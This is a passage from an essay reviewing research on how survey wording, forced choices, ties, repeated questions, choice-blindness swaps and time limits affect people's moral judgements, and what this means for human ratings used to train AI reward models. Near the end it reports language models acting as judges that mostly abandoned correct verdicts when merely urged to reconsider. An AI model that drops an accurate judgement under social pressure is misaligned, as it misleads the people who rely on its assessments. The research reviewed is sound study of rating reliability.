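These answers are compatible. Someone can think it best to ignore gender, second best to save the woman and worst to save the man, just as a rater can pick the better of two responses even if she considers both wrong.

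The 87.7 per cent is also weak evidence of how strongly people felt. When the two groups differ only in gender, even a slight preference for women is enough to decide the answer. In the Moral Machine, where gender competed with other considerations, it had only a weak effect.

People might have chosen "treat equally" only because it does not mention killing, so Bigman and Gray reworded this third option in a second study with 843 Americans. In the new version, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and social status (84.7 per cent). The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

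In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other's also depended on personal features, including age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9 per cent of the time. But this was also a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children, but was appalled that they might spare executives before homeless people, could reject the use of status only by rejecting the use of age as well.

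### The reply from the Moral Machine's creators

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, accept that how people are asked can change their answers, and that their users could not say explicitly that a dimension should not count. They add that users could have said so indirectly. Someone who thought cars should ignore age could have decided every case on other grounds, such as always keeping the car on course. If millions had done this, age would have come last among the nine dimensions.

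That argument rules out nearly everyone having ignored age, but many people may still have done so. The 49-point advantage for the young would arise if 49 per cent of users always spared the young and the other 51 per cent ignored age. It would also arise if every user spared the young about three times in four.

Awad and colleagues object more convincingly to the wording of the third option. In the first study, two answers mentioned killing and the third had only pleasant associations. The third could have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which describes the same policy but sounds much worse. The second study used wording between these extremes, and for half of the questions the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. Direct questions about equality also invite answers that make people look good or that they think the researchers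 want. Few people would like to say in a survey that a doctor's life is worth more than a homeless person's, even if they believe it.

Social desirability is hard to measure from these data, because sincere egalitarians and people who want to seem egalitarian give the same answer. The effect of wording is easier to judge and was large, but more than nine in ten people still chose to ignore gender after the rewording. The majority who chose to ignore age shrank considerably.

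The reply also contains new evidence from Moral Machine users. After making their 13 decisions, users could agree to help explain them, and those who agreed saw a page with a slider for each dimension. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and users who wanted the two treated equally could leave or place it in the middle. The sliders avoided loaded words such as "kill" and "equally". More than 99 per cent of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider, giving answers from 585,531 users.

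Users' sliders mostly agreed with their choices, leaning clearly towards humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally. Users most often set the slider to equality for gender, fitness, swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers, which had only weak effects on their choices. The one clear exception was social status, where users had favoured high-status characters when choosing but most often set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices revealed an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it.

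### Where the sliders started

Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, which the software calculated from the choices the user had just made. A user who left a slider alone therefore appeared to confirm those choices, whether she agreed with the estimate or didn't bother to change it. Depending on the dimension, between 190,862 and 581,496 users moved the slider, so on at least one dimension about two thirds of users left it where it was.

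Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the users who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. This deals with inattention but not with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested starting point when adjusting an estimate. Someone who believes in equal treatment and finds the age slider far over towards the baby may drag it only part of the way back to the middle. Anchoring cannot fully explain the final positions, though, because users did move the status slider away from what their choices implied. Starting the sliders at random positions would have shown how much anchoring mattered, because without it the final positions would not depend on the starting ones.

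It is also unclear what users were asked to report with the sliders. The reply says the sliders showed how important users thought each dimension should be. The 2018 paper says users could edit a summary of their decisions to report the "self-perceived importance of the nine dimensions in their decisions". A user who read the task the second way would have described how she had chosen. If her sliders matched her choices, that would show that she knew her own reasons, but not that she endorsed them.

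### What equal treatment would mean on the road

In a forced choice, a car that treats a man and a woman equally still has to hit one of them. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most people who choose equality want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should have no influence on the decision. Several rules are impartial in this sense. The car could choose at random, alternate between swerving and staying on course, or always stay on course. If a woman is in its path, always staying on course kills her without regard to her gender, but gives her and the man on the pavement very different chances of survival. Random choice gives them the same chance, but it would also give a group of three no better odds than a single person.

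Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about accidents involving age, gender and social status. The third answer specified one of the three rules instead of "treat equally", and every participant judged all nine combinations of rule and characteristic. They chose the impartial answer 68 per cent of the time. Staying on course was the most popular rule (76 per cent), followed by random choice (67 per cent) and alternation (61 per cent). It may have been the most popular for reasons other than a stronger commitment to impartiality, because some people consider it less wrong to let a car continue than to make it swerve into someone.

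The table compares this study with the first two by Bigman and Gray.

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups' lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Participants rejected gender as a reason almost regardless of the wording. The results for age did depend on the wording, and most participants preferred to save the child once the answer options spelled out what the car would do. The three studies used different samples, and the last was small, so wording alone may not explain the steady decline. Still, the Moral Machine's forced choices seem a better guide to what people believe about age than about gender or status. The forced choices alone could not have revealed this difference, because people who had to choose favoured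 one side on all three.

Awad and colleagues leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or elicit different parts of preferences that are still unsettled. The results for gender look like stable preferences, and those for age look more like unsettled ones. Many people may have no firm view on whether a child's life should count for more until they are asked in a particular way.

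### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

Raters of AI responses also give different answers when the question format changes. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two formats using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen paid workers rated single responses from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the responses in pairs and picked the better one or declared them equal. Both groups had the same guidelines, which mentioned accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and the workers' own judgement. For 500 pairs, Bansal and colleagues combined three workers' verdicts in each format, then checked whether workers had picked the higher-rated response.

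The two formats agreed on only 40.6 per cent of pairs. If ratings and picks had been unrelated but had each kept the same overall share of wins and ties, they would have agreed on about 33 per cent. In most of the mismatches, which made up 45 per cent of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14 per cent of all pairs.

The format may not explain much of this disagreement, because different people did the rating and the picking. Bansal and colleagues measured how well workers agreed with one another within the paired format, giving half a point if only one side had said "equal", and reported 62.7 per cent agreement. Scoring the comparison between ratings and picks the same way gives about 63 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first compares one worker with three and the second compares three with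 three, but they suggest that switching formats changed the verdicts little more than switching workers did.

The workers' explanations still suggest that the format had some effect. In one case, workers who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated the responses separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for ignoring the instructions. Dullness is easier to notice when a livelier answer is alongside. If something similar happened with the sick note, a rater who saw only the friendly response B might focus on the lie, while a rater who also saw the scolding response A might focus on the scolding.

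A later dataset showed much closer agreement between ratings and choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had the same people first rate two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then choose between them. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. This is not a replication, because people who have just rated one response higher are likely to choose it, if only to be consistent, and Wang and colleagues removed outlying judgements before calculating the correlation. The result shows that ratings and choices need not conflict when one person gives both. Neither study asked for a moral verdict, so the size of the effect on moral judgements is unknown.

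### Ties between AI responses

Wang and colleagues did not let raters call two responses equally good, because they wanted them to look for small differences rather than avoid choosing. The only alternative was to say that neither response was valid. Raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with the same helpfulness rating. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that choices capture finer distinctions than ratings. But raters who share a taste for one style would produce the same result, just as people who thought gender irrelevant agreed on saving women.

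*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) says that annotation guidelines are typically written to rule out ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on data without ties misjudges how strongly people prefer one response, assuming that raters who see a tie pick at random. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that forced choices can be more misleading than this assumption implies. If the 97.9 per cent who favoured equal treatment had chosen at random when forced to choose, the share sparing women could not have been much above 51 per cent, but it was 87.7 per cent.

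Suppose 40 of 100 raters think response A is morally better than B, and 60 see no moral difference. If raters can declare a tie, A wins 40 to 0 with 60 ties. If they must pick a response and the 60 choose at random, A wins about 70 to 30, which is a lead of 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry formula. If all 60 choose B for its friendlier tone, B wins 60 to 40 and leads by 0.41, even though no rater thinks B is morally better.

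A tie option helps only if people use it for real ties. Voters on Chatbot Arena mostly seem to use it that way. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of models with many votes, and 21.1 per cent where the two models were almost evenly matched. But some raters may use ties to avoid a hard decision. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which people compared the aesthetic quality of works, reports individual tie rates from 0 to 25.7 per cent, and raters who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus.

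AI judges have similar trouble with close pairs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models pairs of good responses to score individually and to compare directly. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both models often named a winner in direct comparisons. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that adding superficial features that an AI judge favours reversed about 35 per cent of its direct comparisons, but only 9 per cent of its verdicts when it scored each response alone.

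A single tie option is also as ambiguous as "treat equally". A rater who declares a tie between the two answers to the sick-note request may think that both are acceptable, that A's contempt is as bad as B's lie, or that the matter is too trivial to be a moral question. She may also be undecided. Separate options for these four positions would let her say which she means.

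## Whether raters repeat and recognise their own verdicts

If a rater picks response A today and response B next week, although nothing about the sick note has changed, at least one of her choices probably doesn't express a settled belief. Researchers have tested how firmly people hold their verdicts by asking the same question again, and by showing people a verdict they never gave, as if it were their own, to see whether they object.

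### Repeated choices about who gets a kidney

The most direct evidence on repeated moral choices comes from a study of kidney allocation rather than AI responses. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Participants had nothing to gain from either answer, and there was no difference in tone to influence their choice.

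Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled so that people would not recognise the repeats. Participants could take part in up to five sessions, on average about two days apart. Of the 1,410 who started, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404.

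Keswani and colleagues varied the difficulty of the repeated comparisons. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the features were evenly split, either two against two or four against four. For each person and comparison, they calculated

response stability = times the person chose her more frequent answer / times she saw the comparison

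On average, people went against their more frequent answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often in the hard cases.

People contradict themselves more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A person who judged the same comparison six times by tossing a coin would depart from her more frequent answer about 34 per cent of the time on average, rather than 50, because one side usually comes up more often by luck. In the hardest cases, therefore, people departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by tossing a coin.

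*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from two earlier studies with fewer people and more repetition. One analysis included 19 participants and the other 52, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time when one patient had a clearly stronger claim. On three disputed comparisons, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six repeated comparisons.

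Accidental selections explain little of this. After each choice in the larger study, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and let participants go back. They did so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

### Slow answers and close calls

In the kidney studies, slow answers tended to be less stable than quick ones. On the three disputed comparisons, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers that went against a person's usual choice took 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average, while those that matched it took 9.1 to 10.0. Keswani and colleagues scaled each person's response times from 0 for the fastest to 1 for the slowest. Going from 0 to 1 was associated with a drop in stability of about 8 percentage points.

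This counts against the idea that unstable answers come mainly from people who rush. It does not show that thinking longer makes people less consistent, because a hard case can both slow a person down and leave her unsure. Only experiments that impose deadlines can separate the effect of thinking time from the effect of difficulty.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. Both teams used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a score for each patient. People's choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer.

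The formula predicts frequent reversals in close cases even for someone whose moral weights never change. A gap of 1.4 points between two patients gives the higher-scoring one an 80 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2.75 gives 94 per cent. Frequent reversals are also compatible with a firm belief that two patients have equal claims, because participants had no tie option.

### A changed mind or noise

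A person can also reverse a choice because she has reconsidered it. Suppose two participants each see a comparison six times. One answers A, A, A, A, B, B, and the other answers A, B, A, A, B, A. Both have a response stability of 67 per cent, because the formula ignores the order of the answers. The first participant may have decided partway through that years on the waiting list matter more than she had thought, in which case her later answers are the better guide to her considered belief. The second participant's answers look more like noise, meaning variation unrelated to her moral views. Repeating a comparison within one session helps to distinguish noise from reconsideration, because few people revise a moral view and change it back within about 20 minutes.

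Keswani and colleagues looked for changes of mind by estimating each person's weights separately for every session and checking whether the sets predicted the same choices. The predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. They then split participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their estimated weights were. 147 people were in the more stable half both times, 153 were in the less stable half both times, and about 100 were in the more stable half only once.

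People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought mattered most, or because they had grown tired and looked for a shortcut. Those who were unstable on both measures kept using many features and changing how much each one counted. They may have been answering carelessly or weighing every case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

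Some of the change in the estimated weights is also measurement error, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a person's priorities precisely. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating participants who always followed a fixed set of rules. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant still disagreed on about 10 to 12 per cent of all possible comparisons, compared with about 15 to 20 per cent for real participants. More than half of the apparent change between sessions would therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed.

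### Repeated choices between AI responses

Researchers have rarely asked raters to repeat a response comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one small test, in a study of whether people like chatbots that use their personal information. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

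They preferred the same response 68.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called their preferred response "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better", although with so few comparisons this difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who gives her usual answer 80 per cent of the time would agree with herself on 68 per cent of repeats, so these choices were about as stable as those in the hardest kidney cases. Probably few of the questions were moral ones, and ten people are too few to represent raters in general.

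People can be more consistent when the question is descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again later in reversed order. No rating changed by more than one point. But one point is a quarter of the scale's range, and a shift of that size would often be enough to reverse a choice between two responses of similar quality.

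### Four kinds of answer

An unstable answer may come from someone who never had an opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions at different times often gave answers that had little to do with their earlier ones. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this finding to AI training, and distinguish four kinds of answer that a rater might give:

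- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater forms while answering.
- A measurement artefact arises from the task itself, for example when a rater misreads a response.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

Even a genuine preference in this sense may be a matter of taste rather than morality. A constructed preference may still carry some moral information. If a rater condemns the sick note only when she happens to think of the colleagues who must cover the shift, she has still shown that she cares about them.

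Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 136 pairs of near-identical requests where the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In more than half of these pairs the responses differed, so scoring them differently was not inconsistent. That left 44 pairs in which the request, the response and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

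The researchers read each of the 44 and decided which kind of answer best explained the change:

| Content | Pairs | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political questions | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
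| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that this person saw the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 44 pairs do not show how common unstable answers are, because the researchers selected them for having unstable answers. Only four concerned ethical or political questions, so they show even less about moral judgement. The neat pattern in the table is also partly a result of the method. Ghafouri and colleagues classified changes of score on greetings as non-attitudes because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about a greeting.

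### Similar requests with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording alone changes people's judgements, using the dataset described in *PluriHarms* (2026). Raters in the United States had scored requests to an AI, rather than its responses, from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent and compared each rater's scores for the two versions.

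In about 71 per cent of pairs, the two scores were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. In one pair, both requests were for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, though the first mentioned ignoring alarms and the second mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater scored the first at 100 and the second at 0.

A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters could reasonably have disagreed. On average, raters scored the request about alarms 15 points higher than the one about shutdown. If wording had only added random error, the two averages should have been about the same. Some raters may have read the shutdown request as asking how to get more power from a plant. In another pair, both requests asked how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one ruled out exploiting them, which is a morally relevant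 difference. In the third pair, about the education of bank executives, only 5 per cent of raters scored the two requests more than 30 points apart.

In each of four further pairs, the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other. Raters scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9 per cent of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. A lapse of attention would explain those two scores, but it is hard to think of a moral view that would.

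All these results concern scores for single items. A rater's scores can rise or fall together without changing which response she would pick, just as the psychiatrists could differ in strictness and still choose the same winner. How often scores change is therefore a poor estimate of how often choices change.

### Harm verdicts that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. To measure this, they repeatedly drew five raters at random and counted a request as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They drew first from all raters, then from only the more consistent half, and then from only the less consistent half.

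"Inconsistent" has an unusual meaning here. Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a rater's scores varied across different requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected if the same rater's scores were grouped at random

A rater who thinks some privacy requests are harmless and others very serious will give widely spread scores on that theme, and may get a high ratio because she draws careful distinctions. Another rater who gives every privacy request 95 will appear perfectly consistent, though she may not have thought about any of them.

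The more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But strict raters, who put most requests on a theme near the top of the scale, have little room to vary, so they may appear more consistent for purely arithmetical reasons. Dropping the less consistent half would also raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

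The detailed results list 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the published 18.6 per cent seems to combine the two counts (28 of 150). If so, removing the less consistent raters flipped about 11 per cent of verdicts. That is still substantial, but it shows that the verdict depends on who votes, not that the excluded raters lacked beliefs.

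### Whether inconsistency matters for training

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate objections, such as that errors average out over many raters or that a more elaborate statistical model could account for them. They reply that averaging removes only errors that go in both directions, and that a developer should discard non-attitudes but might keep constructed preferences and improve the question. The reply is sound up to a point, but its weak point is the main evidence for a one-sided error, the link between inconsistency and permissiveness.

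Another objection is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of requests. But attention can also vary with content, and few people concentrate hard on repeated greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent answers would improve the resulting AI.

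Their answer to the complaint about cost is the most persuasive. If a developer pays 50 cents for each of 10,000 judgements, repeating 5 per cent of them adds 250 dollars to a bill of 5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items for each rater, but even 20 would give only a rough estimate for one person. If she agrees with herself 70 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 10 percentage points.

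### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

People sometimes fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for one they rejected, an effect called choice blindness. In the original experiment, which *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding a photograph. On some trials, the experimenter had used a card trick to give them the photograph of the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time.

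Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the method to response comparisons. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After some choices, a new page showed a single response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice in writing. For each person, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected.

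Participants reported 9 per cent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen a response that referred to the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the rejected response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it for its specific and accurate information.

The written justifications give a more mixed picture than the 91 per cent:

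| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people described merits of the response they had originally chosen, although they were looking at a different one, so they had evidently kept some memory of it. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it; complaints about the quality of the displayed response did not count. When everyone's answers to a later questionnaire are included, 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Language models first coded the justifications, and Wu then checked the coding.

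Many participants may also have had little to remember. They agreed with the original raters' choices only 56.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that many pairs gave them no strong reason to prefer either response.

### Reversed answers to moral questions

Moral opinions should be harder to swap unnoticed than opinions about unfamiliar text, and an older experiment suggests that they are, though by less than one might hope. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and gave them a paper questionnaire on a clipboard. Participants rated their agreement with 12 statements on a scale of 1 to 9. Half saw general principles, and the rest saw statements on current issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

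When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of paper had come off and exposed altered versions of some statements. A person who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email now found her mark beside the claim that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, including two whose statements had been altered.

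Participants corrected 47.2 per cent of the reversals, either immediately or when the experimenter later asked whether anything had seemed odd. But 69 per cent accepted at least one, and 53 per cent argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when their original rating was near either end of the scale, but they still missed 31.4 per cent of reversals of the most extreme answers.

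Hall and colleagues had participants read each statement aloud, repeated the answer back to them, and also counted suspicions that came up only in the final interview. Wu's participants worked alone at a screen, and Wu counted only what they wrote at the time. Because of these differences, the gap between Hall's 47 per cent and Wu's 9 per cent does not measure how much better people know their moral views.

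### What a missed swap can prove

Hall and colleagues hesitate to conclude that people who accept a swapped answer had no real reason for the original one, because that would mean about half of their participants had no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They suggest that moral attitudes may be more flexible than we suppose, and that some flexibility may be reasonable on complicated questions.

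People can overlook a false record of their own judgement and still be able to report the true one, so forgetting, though a simpler explanation, cannot account for every missed change. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate 20 faces and later showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed about 41 per cent of the changes. When then asked to recall their original ratings, they gave the false one in only 3 per cent of cases, and they remembered no better when they had noticed the change than when they had missed it.

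Some people may notice a swap and not report it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupil size for signs of this, and Wu reads their results as evidence that it sometimes happens. Trust in the interface is another likely reason people don't object. A paid worker who reads "You selected this response" has good reason to believe it, because websites rarely display the wrong choice and people do misclick. In the Swedish experiment, those who corrected an answer typically assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

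The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett add in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* that the person may be mistaken about what she chose, or may have changed her choice without realising it. In a summary of their argument, *Ema and Lisa* (2020), they say they think many cases are changes. If she has changed her choice, she knows what she thinks now but not that she thought otherwise a minute ago.

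Suppose a rater rejects the false sick note because she thinks lying to an employer is wrong. The next page wrongly shows it as her choice, and she writes that it is friendly and clear. She may have forgotten, trusted the page or changed her mind. In each case, her objection to lying could still have influenced her original choice. A better test would be to repeat the original comparison a few days later and see whether she still rejects the note.

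Swaps do undermine the explanations people give afterwards. In Wu's experiment, a fifth of the justifications for swapped choices described merits of a response the writer had rejected. If people can give such reasons for a choice they never made, a plausible reason for a real choice is weaker evidence of why they made it than it appears. This limits the remedy Keswani and colleagues propose for interpreting unstable choices, although reasons that a person gives before choosing, or repeats on several occasions, would be more convincing.

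The experiment also provides little evidence about errors in real training data. Wu changed what participants saw only after they had chosen, so a developer would have recorded the choice correctly. Wu separately tested the effect of wrongly recorded choices by reversing some before training two reward models. Reversing 10 per cent lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone could easily overlook a good deal of instability.

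AI judges usually recognise their own verdicts, but they don't necessarily stick to them. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had preferred the other response, while their earlier answer was still in the conversation. Nine of them accepted the false claim no more than 1.5 per cent of the time. When Wu described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, the typical model changed its verdict 91.4 per cent of the time.

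### Consistent choices that are not moral

A choice can accurately measure a moral belief only if it stays the same for as long as the belief does. If a rater's view of the sick note is constant but her choices change, something other than that view is determining them. Reversals are a bad sign unless the call was close or the rater really changed her mind. A rater who regularly reverses a choice she claims to feel strongly about is not reporting a settled belief.

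However, consistency does not show that the choice is moral. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always reads "helpful" in her own way will pass every consistency test. So will a rater who always picks the friendlier response, or one who faithfully applies a company rule she disagrees with.

Filtering raters by consistency could even remove the moral judgements and keep the rest. Suppose one rater cares only about tone and thinks B better by 3.0 because it is friendly. She picks B 95 per cent of the time, and any two of her verdicts agree about 91 per cent of the time. Another rater ignores tone and thinks A morally better by 1.0. She picks A 73 per cent of the time, and any two of her verdicts agree only about 61 per cent of the time. A developer who required 70 per cent agreement would keep the first rater and discard the second, the only one who considered whether lying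 is wrong.

The kidney studies suggest this is a practical danger. Keswani and colleagues found that people who considered more features gave less stable answers, as did people facing harder cases. A strict filter for consistency would therefore favour raters who use simple rules, and simple rules about tone are among the easiest to follow. A rater who always picks the friendlier response would be detected only if someone swapped the tones of the two responses before asking her again.

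## Moral judgements made under time limits

A considered moral belief requires adequate time, and some paid raters work against a timer. A rater who spends half a minute on the two sick-note responses may or may not reach the verdict she would reach after an evening's thought. The kidney studies recorded how long people took to answer but did not control it. To test the effect of time, psychologists randomly give some participants a short deadline and others plenty of time. They designed most of these experiments to test a theory about moral dilemmas, not to study raters.

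### Greene's two processes

Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed the dual-process theory of moral judgement in 2001. As Rehren (2024) explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, the theory distinguishes quick, effortless, unconscious thinking from slow, effortful, conscious thinking. The theory holds that quick thinking tends to produce deontological judgements, which people can most naturally justify by rights and duties, while slow thinking tends to produce consequentialist (or utilitarian) judgements, which rest on impartially weighing costs and benefits.

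Two dilemmas illustrate the theory. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Greene thinks this is because the thought of pushing someone to his death causes a strong immediate reaction, which slow thinking rarely overrides, while the thought of hitting a switch causes a weak one or none. If he is right, people in a hurry should give fewer consequentialist answers, especially in cases like the footbridge.

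In 2008, Greene and colleagues had 82 people judge moral dilemmas while searching for digits. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports that this distraction slowed consequentialist answers by about 0.75 seconds but did not make them less common.

### Two experiments with students

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, found that students answered some moral dilemmas differently under time pressure, as predicted. They gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas and asked whether an action that would harm one person for the good of others was morally right. After reading each dilemma, one group had eight seconds to answer, and the other had to wait three minutes. Three dilemmas involved using physical force on a victim as a means of saving others. Hurried students said no to these 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31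 per cent for those who waited. The two groups did not differ reliably on the other seven.

In a second experiment, Suter and Hertwig set no fixed deadline for 80 students, but told half to answer quickly and intuitively and half to deliberate for as long as they liked. The quick group said no 50 per cent of the time and the deliberating group 32 per cent, almost the same figures as in the first experiment. But another group of 34, who answered intuitively after a three-minute distraction, said no 31 per cent of the time. Conscious reasoning may therefore not explain the delay's effect.

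The students had up to 35 seconds to read each dilemma before the clock started, so some may have decided while reading. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, made early decisions harder by scrolling the text past 189 students two and a half lines at a time. Hurried students then had about 4.4 seconds to answer, plus two more after a warning. They gave fewer consequentialist answers than students with unlimited time, as Greene's theory predicts. But the deadline had a larger effect on dilemmas where the harm was an impersonal side effect. Consequentialist answers to those dilemmas fell from 54 to 39 per cent. The theory predicts a larger effect on dilemmas where someone has to use force on a victim.

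Their second experiment comes closest to testing whether a person's quick verdict matches her slower one. Sixty-five students answered each dilemma within six seconds and then answered again with no time limit. Consequentialist answers became more common the second time, but only in the dilemmas that people find hardest. The same thing happened when students were asked whether refusing to act was appropriate, so the hurried students were not simply saying no to everything. However, the instructions mentioned that students might want to change their minds, which may have encouraged some to do so.

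### A larger test in three countries

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with about 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Everyone judged whether the action was morally right in the switch and footbridge dilemmas and two others. In the fumes dilemma, a hospital watchman can redirect poisonous fumes from a room with three patients to a room with one. In the lifeboat dilemma, passengers can stay afloat only by throwing overboard an injured person who will die anyway.

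In the main experiment, 1,102 people had to either answer within 35 seconds or wait 35 seconds before answering. The table shows how often each group gave the consequentialist answer.

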